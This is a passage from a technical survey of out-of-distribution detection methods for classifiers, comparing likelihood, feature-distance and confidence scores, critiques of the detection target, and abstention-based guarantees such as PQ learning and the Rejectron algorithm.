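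A *typicality test* flags inputs whose log likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that the test succeeds on many of the difficult pairs of datasets, but that its results on the same pair differ greatly between generative models. Kirichenko and colleagues note that the test cannot detect OOD data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of familiar data. They also object that tests on batches of inputs assume that each batch is entirely familiar or entirely OOD.

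Choi and colleagues took the average log likelihood from an ensemble of five models and subtracted the variance. This score, called WAIC, had an AUROC of 1.00 for street numbers. The result surprised them because their analysis of Gaussians implied that the score shouldn't work.

Diffusion models allow other tests. One of them, SCOPED, introduced in 2025, computes

$$T(x) = \frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{-\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla s(x))}$$

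where s is the score function, and flags inputs for which T is unusual. For the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, T is the squared distance from the origin divided by 1,000. It is therefore about 1 for typical samples and 0 at the origin. It is also 1 at (1, 1, …, 1), so it shares that weakness of other typicality tests.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compiles results for many of these methods. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The last column averages these three results with three more that use celebrity faces as the familiar data. DoSE checks whether several statistics of a generative model are typical, and MSMA uses the score function at several noise levels.

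| Method | Street numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.064 | 0.914 | 0.520 | 0.368 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.928 | 0.532 | 0.464 |
| Typicality test | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.548 | 0.759 |
| DoSE | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.571 | 0.904 |
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.482 |
| MSMA | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.901 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | 0.940 | 0.477 | 0.852 |

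WAIC scores 0.143 on street numbers here, compared with 1.00 in the original paper. Choi and colleagues had suggested that the likelihood a model assigns to street numbers may be very sensitive to its starting weights and settings, which could explain the difference. Either way, a developer would need to test the method on their own models and the relevant OOD inputs before relying on it.

The better repairs have largely recovered far-OOD detection, and recent work has reduced the computation it needs. SCOPED evaluates its network twice per image and computes two derivatives, while the diffusion likelihood needs 1,000 evaluations. But no method in the table does much better than chance at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. An energy-based model in the same comparison reached an AUROC of 0.830 on that pair, so some near-OOD detection from pixels is possible. The largest gain came when Barkley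 and colleagues applied a version of SCOPED to the features of a large pretrained network instead of to pixels, which raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.969.

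## The view that unfamiliar inputs lie far away in feature space

Barkley and colleagues got their best result by replacing pixels with a network's features. A large family of detectors also uses features, flagging an input if its features lie far from those of the training data. The features usually come from the classifier the developer already has.

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two images are. Suppose we photograph a fence of alternating black and white slats, then shift the picture sideways by one slat. Every pixel switches between black and white, but the picture still shows the same fence. A plain grey image is only half as far from the original. A trained classifier usually gives both fence pictures similar features because it has learned to ignore small shifts. Some learnability theorems require a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and such a gap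 is more plausible in feature space than in pixel space.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known detector of this kind. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record each one's feature vector f(x).
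2. Average the vectors in each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract each vector's own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. Every class shares this matrix.
4. For a new input, compute the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to each class mean, and use the negative of the smallest as the score:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

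The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much familiar features vary along it. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.01, and a class has its mean at (0, 0). After rescaling, the point (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1 from the mean, and (0, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25. The second point is nearer to the mean by ordinary distance, but it is five standard deviations away, while the first is only one.

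Lee and colleagues justify the method by assuming that each class's features follow a Gaussian with the same covariance Σ. The squared distance then expands into a term f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x), which is the same for every class, plus terms that are linear in f(x). The common term cancels when the classifier compares classes, leaving linear logits followed by softmax, as in an ordinary output layer. The cancelled term doesn't help identify the right class, but it helps show how far the input is from all the classes. However, a network with a softmax output need not have Gaussian features.

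For a CIFAR-10 network tested on street numbers, this simple version had an FPR@95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for MSP. Lee and colleagues reduced it to 3.6% by altering the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers, but they tuned these additions on images from the same OOD dataset as the test. For a CIFAR-100 network tested on photographs of scenes, the full detector had an FPR@95 of 9.1%, compared with 54.4% for ODIN. When they tuned on *adversarial* images instead (familiar images altered to fool the classifier), the full detector's rate rose to 43.4% and ODIN's to 68.4%.

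### Directions that don't help

The squared distance adds up contributions from every direction, including those in which unfamiliar inputs look ordinary. Suppose OOD inputs are five standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in 500 others. The unusual direction contributes 25. The others contribute about 500 in total, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the extra 25 is easy to miss. AUROC would be about 0.70, even though the unusual direction alone would give nearly 1.

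Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this pattern when they tested a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. The OOD images were farther away in the 120 directions where features varied most, but the remaining directions masked the difference. Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* takes the squared distance to each class and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, ignoring class. Directions in which the classes don't differ add nearly the same amount to both distances, so their contributions nearly cancel. This is a likelihood ratio, with the single Gaussian as the background model.

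The relative distance raised AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810 on this pair of datasets and from 0.531 to 0.690 on a genomics benchmark. MSP, the simplest baseline, had already reached 0.801 and 0.665, so most of the gain only brought the distance up to that level. With a vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better than the relative one (0.944 versus 0.931).

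Changing the covariance matrix also helps. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that its adjustment raised the average AUROC of the plain distance on near-OOD tests from 0.688 to 0.798.

Developers can't tell from ID data alone which feature directions will matter for detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose how many principal components of the features to keep, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet networks. But components chosen to detect one OOD dataset could make another harder to detect.

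### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

A class's features may not form a single cluster. If indoor photographs of dogs form one cluster and outdoor photographs another, the class mean may fall in the empty space between them, and the Mahalanobis detector would rate inputs near that mean as the most familiar.

Sun, Ming and colleagues found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) that real features fail a statistical test for normality. Their detector divides each feature vector by its length, stores the training vectors, and measures the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. This detector would count a point between the two clusters of dogs as unfamiliar.

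On the same CIFAR-10 network, average FPR@95 over five OOD datasets was 29.2% with nearest neighbours and 37.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five, including one of street numbers, but very badly on the other two. The difference was larger on ImageNet. With features from *supervised contrastive learning*, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and those of different classes far apart, average FPR@95 was 38.5% with nearest neighbours and 63.2% with the Mahalanobis distance.

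Sun and colleagues report that dividing each feature vector by its length lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points. They also offer a theoretical justification, but it assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the region where familiar features are dense. This resembles the assumption behind Bishop's density threshold, applied here to features.

### Combining features with logits

Logits omit some of the information in the features. If a classifier has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Conversely, a detector that measures only how unusual the features are may ignore how strongly they support a particular class.

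Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two. They find the main directions of variation in the training features and measure the length of whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside them, called the *residual*. They multiply this length by a constant α, chosen so that its average on training data matches the average maximum logit, and treat the result as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The softmax probability of that class is the OOD score. It ranks inputs in the same order as

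$$\alpha\,\|\text{residual}\| - \log\sum_{k} e^{z_k}$$

which is the scaled residual plus the energy from the section on confidence.

Suppose images of a spaniel and an aeroplane both produce a cat logit of 6 and a dog logit of 9. Energy and MSP give both images the same score. If their scaled residuals are 8 and 12, ViM's extra class gets a probability of 0.26 for the spaniel and 0.95 for the aeroplane. On one ImageNet network, ViM's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method.

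### Feature vectors of very different lengths

The Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs far better on some networks than on others that classify equally well. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. The vectors of a class should have similar lengths if they follow a high-dimensional Gaussian, but in many networks the lengths vary widely within and between classes. Inputs with short vectors then tend to get scores that mark them as familiar, whether they are ID or OOD. Images of a single colour often produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the detector can miss them.

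Müller and Hein repair the detector by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. They tested this on 44 ImageNet networks. On three networks, the original detector failed between 5 and 14 of 17 simple tests with synthetic images, and the repaired one failed none. The table gives average FPR@95 over all 44 networks and five OOD datasets.

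| Detector | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Three networks did worse with normalisation. Two of them were vision transformers whose feature lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts.

These results also suggest that much of the apparent advantage of dropping the Gaussian assumption in the nearest-neighbour experiments may have come from normalisation, since the nearest-neighbour detector always used normalised features. On a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, Müller and Hein found that normalisation reduced the Mahalanobis detector's FPR@95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, slightly below the 47.0% for nearest neighbours.

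No detector suits every network, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work well for a given network from eight measurements of how its training features are arranged. They fitted the predictor on one architecture and tested it on another. The average performance gap between the best detector on the predictor's shortlist and the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. A developer would still have to identify the best detector on the shortlist.

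### What a classifier doesn't keep

All these detectors depend on the network giving unfamiliar inputs different features, but it is trained only to separate the familiar classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. A network can separate cats from vehicles without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals largely overlapped. No distance measure can recover a difference that is missing from the features, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

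The overlap is often only partial. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a vision transformer's features into many components, only a few of which are active for any image. OOD images activated the main components of the class the network mistook them for, but more weakly than real members of that class did, and with the activation spread more evenly. The features therefore still contained some information about unfamiliarity.

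### Training on a single domain

A network can also lose much more obvious differences. If every training image is a microscope slide, for example, then recognising that an image is a slide doesn't help predict its label. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make this into a theorem. They divide an input x into class features and independent *domain features* x_d, which identify the kind of image. They then consider a representation z that keeps everything needed to predict the label y and minimises

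$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

Here I is mutual information, and β is the value of a bit of information about the label relative to the penalty for storing a bit. If β is 10, a bit that helps predict the label brings a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 1, while a bit about the domain brings only the penalty. The best representation therefore has I(x_d; z) = 0.

The theorem describes ideal compression, and Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may compress only partly. Also, mutual information over the training images describes only how z varies among those images, so it doesn't determine which features the network will compute for a very different kind of image.

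*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) connects the problem to *neural collapse*, in which the training features of C classes end up varying in only C − 1 dimensions. It calls this geometry catastrophic for OOD detection because changes of domain don't show up in the features. This follows only if the network also maps unfamiliar images into the same dimensions. If their features moved even slightly in a direction where familiar features hardly vary, the Mahalanobis distance would be very large, as in the example above with a variance of 0.01. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite experiments in which stronger collapse improved detection.

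Yang, Kar and colleagues tested the idea on 11 datasets that each cover one domain, such as tissue slides, satellite images or food. For OOD inputs, they used images from a withheld third of the classes in the same domain, and images from other domains. The table gives average FPR@95 for fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers, leaving out one atypical dataset of rocks. It also includes a small version of DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a wide variety of images, which they did not fine-tune.

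| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier's features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis, classifier's features | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours on classifier's features | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The classifiers often missed images from other domains, which should be easy to detect. On satellite images, MSP accepted 49.8% of images from other domains, compared with 41.3% of images showing new types of land use. The features still retained much of the domain information. On the same networks, the Mahalanobis distance missed less than half as many images from other domains as MSP did, so part of MSP's failure came from how it used the features.

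### Richer training and earlier layers

One possible response is to train networks on objectives that reward more than separating the familiar classes. DINOv2 supports this approach, since its features allowed almost perfect detection of images from other domains. When Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned the network on each narrow dataset, the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR@95 on other domains rose from 0.9% to 25.4%. Without fine-tuning, however, DINOv2 was worse at detecting new classes within the domain. Their two-stage detector therefore uses DINOv2 to reject images from other domains and the classifier's features to check the rest. It largely failed on the rock dataset because a few unusual training images, such as one of a marble countertop, made the first stage too permissive.

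Changing the training objective doesn't necessarily preserve domain information. Supervised contrastive learning helped in Sun and colleagues' tests, but on the single-domain datasets it gave an FPR@95 of 32.9% for other domains, again with nearest neighbours. It still rewards only differences between labelled classes. These networks were trained from scratch, while the ordinary classifiers started from pretrained weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

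Earlier layers may also retain information missing from the last one. In Lee and colleagues' street-number test, combining distances from several layers reduced FPR@95 from 45.5% to 8.5% even without altering the pixels, although they had tuned the layer weights on OOD examples.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) examined the layers of seven kinds of vision network without such tuning. They passed each layer's features through the network's final classification or projection step and used the resulting confidence as the score. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores from several layers helped most with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and very little with ordinary supervised vision transformers. For one version of CLIP, with ImageNet as the familiar data, combining layers reduced average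 FPR@95 from 42.3% to 30.7%.

These scores measure confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well distances in the same layers would have worked. Choosing the layers is also difficult, because the best combination depended on the familiar dataset. Meza De la Jara and colleagues used only unlabelled familiar images to choose the combination whose scores were most concentrated. For the same version of CLIP, this reduced FPR@95 on textures from 57.3% to 25.5% but raised it on one collection of scenes from 37.4% to 45.6%.

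## The view that detectors answer the wrong question

Developers want to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but detectors measure confidence, density or distance in feature space instead. Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains many failures of classifier-based detectors, and that better scores can't remove it. On their account, a confidence score shows whether the model is uncertain about which in-distribution label to assign, and a distance in feature space shows only whether the network's activations are unusual.

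On this view, a detector should instead estimate p(OOD|x), the probability that an input x is OOD, which a classifier cannot learn to do from familiar classes alone. The conclusion is similar to that of the impossibility theorems, but the evidence comes from ordinary networks and datasets, with no adversary choosing the distributions.

### Uncertainty about the label

Li and colleagues distinguish *label uncertainty*, about which familiar label is right, from *OOD uncertainty*, about where the input came from. Either can be high while the other is low.

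Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label fits. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and showed that classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. Confidence scores separated these ambiguous images from images outside ImageNet's thousand classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the opposite error, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. For ImageNet classifiers, every confidence score performed close to chance at detecting images of striped textures.

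These are selected cases. Images with several labels are among the hardest familiar images, and stripes are only one kind of texture. The broader result is harder to dismiss. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors based on confidence scores accepted over 60% of OOD images on average.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on a dataset called Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Its accuracy on familiar test data was 96.3%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, confidence scores accepted 95–96% of inputs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. They accepted 83–88% of inputs from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia text. (The paper's main text puts the QNLI figure above 92%, but its detailed results are lower.)

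A detector with uninformative scores would accept 95% of OOD inputs at this threshold, so the scores were useless for detecting SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may have classified many of these inputs correctly. Whether accepting them was a mistake depends on what the detector is for.

Li and colleagues estimated the best possible performance of feature-based methods by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD examples. They call its remaining error irreducible, because no such method can separate inputs whose features are the same. But a nonlinear classifier might separate some inputs that a linear one can't, so the true minimum error could be lower.

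Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, compared detectors fitted only to familiar data with a linear classifier given labelled OOD examples. Across 19 settings, the linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector matched it. Balachandran considers this consistent with Li and colleagues' analysis. But the gap varied a lot. For memos in a collection of scanned documents, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937, compared with 0.985 for the linear classifier. For posts from a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors reached only 0.51–0.60, compared with 0.882 for the linear classifier.

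Balachandran also found a failure with a much simpler cause. One detector initially scored 0.326 on the memos, far below chance, because memos were among the documents used to train the network and fit the detector. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the detector scored 0.911.

### Whether epistemic uncertainty disappears

Epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about which model is correct, seems better suited to detection than label uncertainty. *probly* (2026), which compares many ways of measuring uncertainty, calls data from an unseen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance".

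Li and colleagues reply by imagining unlimited ID data. The Bayesian distribution over the network's weights then narrows to a single setting, and epistemic uncertainty falls to zero for every input. OOD inputs still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't measure whether an input is OOD.

One experiment used fixed features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and trained one linear layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. It approximated the distribution over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with no epistemic uncertainty.

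The argument assumes that enough familiar data would determine the model's behaviour everywhere, which is true of some models but not others. Suppose a model predicts y = ax plus noise of variance 1, and before training the slope a has mean 0 and variance 1. If all n training inputs are 1 or −1, the variance of a falls to 1/(1+n). The epistemic variance of the prediction at x = 10 is then 100/(1+n), which is 1 after 99 examples and 0.01 after 9,999.

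A second model uses a separate slope b, with the same initial uncertainty, for inputs above 5 or below −5. The training data contain no information about b, so the epistemic variance at x = 10 stays at 100 however many examples are added. Li and colleagues' experiment resembles the first model, because a linear layer on fixed features has little freedom to behave differently away from the training data.

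Their argument therefore holds in general only for OOD inputs inside the ID support, where unlimited data settle the prediction for any reasonable model. Outside the support, a sufficiently flexible model can remain uncertain, but that uncertainty comes entirely from assumptions made before training. In the example, someone had to decide that a different rule might apply beyond 5, and data between −1 and 1 can't show whether 5 was the right boundary.

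Flexible networks trained in the same way may still extrapolate alike. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested an ensemble of six networks on inputs beyond the range of the training data, where the correct output never exceeded 1 in magnitude. The ensemble's error was more than 4, but the disagreement among its members was only about a quarter of that. Disagreement was therefore a poor estimate of error, but it could still be adequate for detection, which only requires more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

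Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, side with Li and colleagues. They point out that the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble of M networks can't exceed log M, which is 1.61 for five networks. This limit alone doesn't prevent detection, which would work perfectly if all OOD inputs reached 1.61 and all familiar ones stayed near zero. Their stronger evidence against using epistemic uncertainty for detection is an experiment in which they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture that was 20% street numbers. Epistemic uncertainty rose together with aleatoric uncertainty, and it wasn't systematically higher for street numbers than for familiar images.

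Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, got a more favourable result from the same pair of datasets. Using their ensemble's mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, they detected street numbers with an AUROC of 0.872 and CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.860. The two results may be compatible, because when Aldomà and colleagues plotted images in order of total uncertainty, street numbers were concentrated at the uncertain end. Mutual information could therefore rank most street numbers above most photographs, even if it differed little between street numbers and the most ambiguous photographs.

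An AUROC of 0.86 is useful but no better than the 0.873 that Meinke and Hein reported on CIFAR-100 images using the plain MSP of a single network. The two results come from different networks, however. Hofman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' critique and warn that their own ranking of uncertainty measures may depend on the kind of shift.

Aldomà and colleagues propose combining the classifier's prediction with an estimate of the input's density. They acknowledge that this density is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues also reject density scores.

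### Adding a "none of these" class

The most direct fix is to give the classifier an extra output for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", then tested it on the other classes in CIFAR-100. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

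A more varied set of outliers than these two classes would presumably cover more of the test images, but it would still have the same limitation as outlier exposure. Li and colleagues conclude that the outliers must be representative of those the system will encounter. They consider this unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars, where developers know that unfamiliar situations will occur, but each one is different.

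### Novelty or error as the target

Other critics think that detecting inputs from a different distribution is the wrong goal. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should catch the model's errors, whichever distribution the inputs come from. They define the model's *scope* as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and call the task of detecting inputs outside it *out-of-model-scope* detection.

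The two goals conflict in two of four cases, shown here for a cat-and-dog classifier that answers "dog" each time.

| Input | Familiar? | Answer | Perfect novelty detector | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a spaniel | Yes | Right | Accepts | Accepts |
| Badly blurred cat | Yes | Wrong | Accepts | Flags |
| Dog in a raincoat | No | Right | Flags | Accepts |
| Fox | No | Wrong | Flags | Flags |

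Even perfect novelty detection wouldn't make a system safe. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 tests, pairing each of 27 out-of-distribution datasets with two network architectures. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors because those errors were on familiar inputs.

A novelty detector would miss a much higher share of a classifier's errors if unfamiliar inputs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the classifier gets 5% of the rest wrong. It makes 595 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches only the 100 on new classes, or 17%.

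The dog in the raincoat is an example of the opposite problem. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged all the brightened images as OOD would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. Li and colleagues argue that designers try to build networks whose outputs stay the same when, for example, an object moves sideways, so using those outputs to detect such covariate shifts works against the design.

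The choice of target also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including one that flags inputs whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features. That monitor caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of shifts, including image corruptions and new varieties of familiar classes. They measured the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all thresholds. No newer score beat simple softmax confidence across the whole range of shifts. Scores designed for OOD detection were best mainly for far-OOD classes.

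A third group of critics objects to the definition of OOD. In 2022, Farquhar and Gal argued in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that "a different distribution" is too ambiguous, and they separated four types of OOD data. They worried that researchers might mistake progress on one type for progress on all. Their argument undermines the idea that detectors have a single right question to answer, though it doesn't imply that errors should be the target.

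Errors are a well-defined target whenever a correct answer exists, but they aren't always what developers care about. In medical imaging, for example, some developers may want a system to refuse unfamiliar inputs even when its answer would be right. Which inputs produce errors also depends on the model, so a monitor may need refitting whenever developers retrain the classifier.

Changing a monitor's target from novelty to classifier errors also gives it no new information about unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that error monitors and novelty monitors usually work the same way, with both fitted to the classifier's training data. An error monitor can therefore fail under the same shifts as the classifier.

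Jaeger and colleagues' results on tissue slides suggest that this happens. They tested ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class, and DeepGamblers, which learns when to decline to answer. The table gives the average error rate among the answers kept.

| Score | Familiar slides | Slides under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1.0% | 14.3% |
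| ConfidNet | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| DeepGamblers | 0.4% | 21.8% |

Both learned scores reduced the error rate by at least half on familiar slides. Under shift, ConfidNet kept only a small advantage and DeepGamblers did much worse than softmax confidence. These results varied a lot between training runs. They also don't isolate the quality of the scores, because the measure also reflects the classifier's own accuracy.

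Defenders of existing detectors can also reply that a substitute measure doesn't have to be perfect. A smoke alarm detects smoke rather than fire, and is useful because the two usually occur together. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors, but notes that many OOD detectors can also detect errors. Li and colleagues show that the link between confidence and familiarity is often weak, especially for near-OOD inputs, but not that it is too weak for every application.

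*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another monitor for landing systems, which would discard a prediction if the network's internal representation lacked the features that such predictions normally rely on. This monitor would not measure novelty or error directly, but it could catch an image that looks valid and produces a confident output for the wrong reasons. Developers must first identify the features to check for, and if they use familiar images to do so, the monitor could still miss an unfamiliar image that happens to activate those features.

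## The view that a system should abstain, using unlabelled test data for a guarantee

A classifier that may decline to answer only has to avoid mistakes; it doesn't have to work out where an input came from, as a detector does. It can answer "dog" for the dog in the raincoat if that answer is safe, and it can decline a familiar input whose label is in doubt. Guérin and colleagues argued on practical grounds for targeting errors. Learning theorists have proved guarantees for that target when the learner also has unlabelled inputs from the new source.

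SAL also uses unlabelled inputs, but its theorem applies only when the new inputs shift the average gradient by at least a minimum amount. The guarantees in this section hold for any new distribution of inputs, including one that an adversary chose.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call their framework *PQ learning*. Training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from a distribution Q. One function f, from a known class C of finite VC dimension, gives the correct label (0 or 1) for every input from either source. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify, and with high probability these must satisfy

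$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[x \notin S] + \Pr_{x\sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)] \le \epsilon$$

The first term is the rejection rate on familiar inputs, and the second is the share of new inputs that the learner classifies wrongly. A learner can easily keep the first at zero by classifying everything, or the second at zero by rejecting everything.

P and Q may overlap in any way. The overlap that prevented detection in some of Fang and colleagues' theorems is harmless here, because an input that both sources produce still has one correct label.

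### An interval on a line

Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval of the line and 0 outside it. If the training data include some 1s, the label is certain everywhere except in two gaps, between the outermost 1s and the nearest 0 on each side. The learner can reject both gaps and make no errors, whatever Q is, without using any test data. No training example fell in those gaps, so they probably contain little of P.

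The hard case is a training set with only 0s. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and suppose 999 training examples are evenly spaced, leaving 1,000 gaps with 0.1% of P in each. The interval of 1s must lie inside one gap, but it could be any of them. A learner that may reject only 2% of P has to accept nearly all the gaps and answer 0 there. If Q produces only points from the hidden interval, the learner will probably get them all wrong. The impossibility proof for detection from ID data alone used a similar narrow gap.

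Now give the learner 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, and let it reject every gap that contains more than 50 of them.

- The interval of 1s lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most 50 errors on these inputs, or 5%.
- At most 19 gaps can each contain more than 50 of 1,000 inputs, so the learner rejects at most 1.9% of P.

If Q produces only points from the hidden interval, all 1,000 inputs land in one gap and the learner rejects that gap. Each input looks normal on its own because it has familiar inputs close by on both sides, so the learner can detect them only by how many fall in the same gap.

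In practice, someone who finds one prohibited image that a content filter misses can send it thousands of times with tiny changes. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this by taking handwritten letters that a classifier misread, making many copies, each with a different slight change to one pixel, and using the copies as half of a test set. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% on this test set, but only 0.8% when the unfamiliar half consisted of capital letters, most of which it rejected. A simple classifier trained to tell training inputs from test inputs handled both test sets well.

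### Rejectron

The interval example relies on knowing what the gaps look like. Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, needs only a procedure that, given any labelled dataset, finds the classifier in C that makes the fewest errors on it.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
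3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything that remains.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The true function f is in C and agrees with h on the training data, so if h were wrong on more inputs than that, f would be a valid choice of c and the algorithm would have continued.

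The rejection rate on P is low because Rejectron never rejects a training example. At most 1/ε comparisons between classifiers define the rejected region, so by the usual VC argument its probability under P is at most roughly d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension of C. A smaller ε therefore lowers the bound on errors but raises the bound on rejections. The two bounds are equal when ε is about √(d/n), ignoring logarithms.

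For intervals, which have a VC dimension d of 2, the full formula guarantees with 99% confidence an error rate of at most 9% and a rejection rate of at most 4.5%, given 100,000 examples of each kind. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, which is small for a neural network, the same guarantee requires about 100 billion examples of each kind.

A better algorithm can't improve much on this rate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for every d there is a class on which any learner's combined error and rejection rate is at least a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled data. In ordinary learning without noise, the error is about d/n. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many examples, compared with ten times in ordinary learning.

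### How many new inputs the learner may reject

PQ learning limits rejections on P, although a developer would usually care more about rejections on Q. No useful limit on those is possible for every Q, because the training data may not determine any of the new labels. Goldwasser and colleagues instead prove that

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\notin S] \le \Pr_{x\sim P}[x\notin S] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If 10% of the new inputs come from an unfamiliar source and the rest from P, the learner rejects at most about 10% more of them than it would of familiar inputs. If Q is wholly new, the learner may reject everything.

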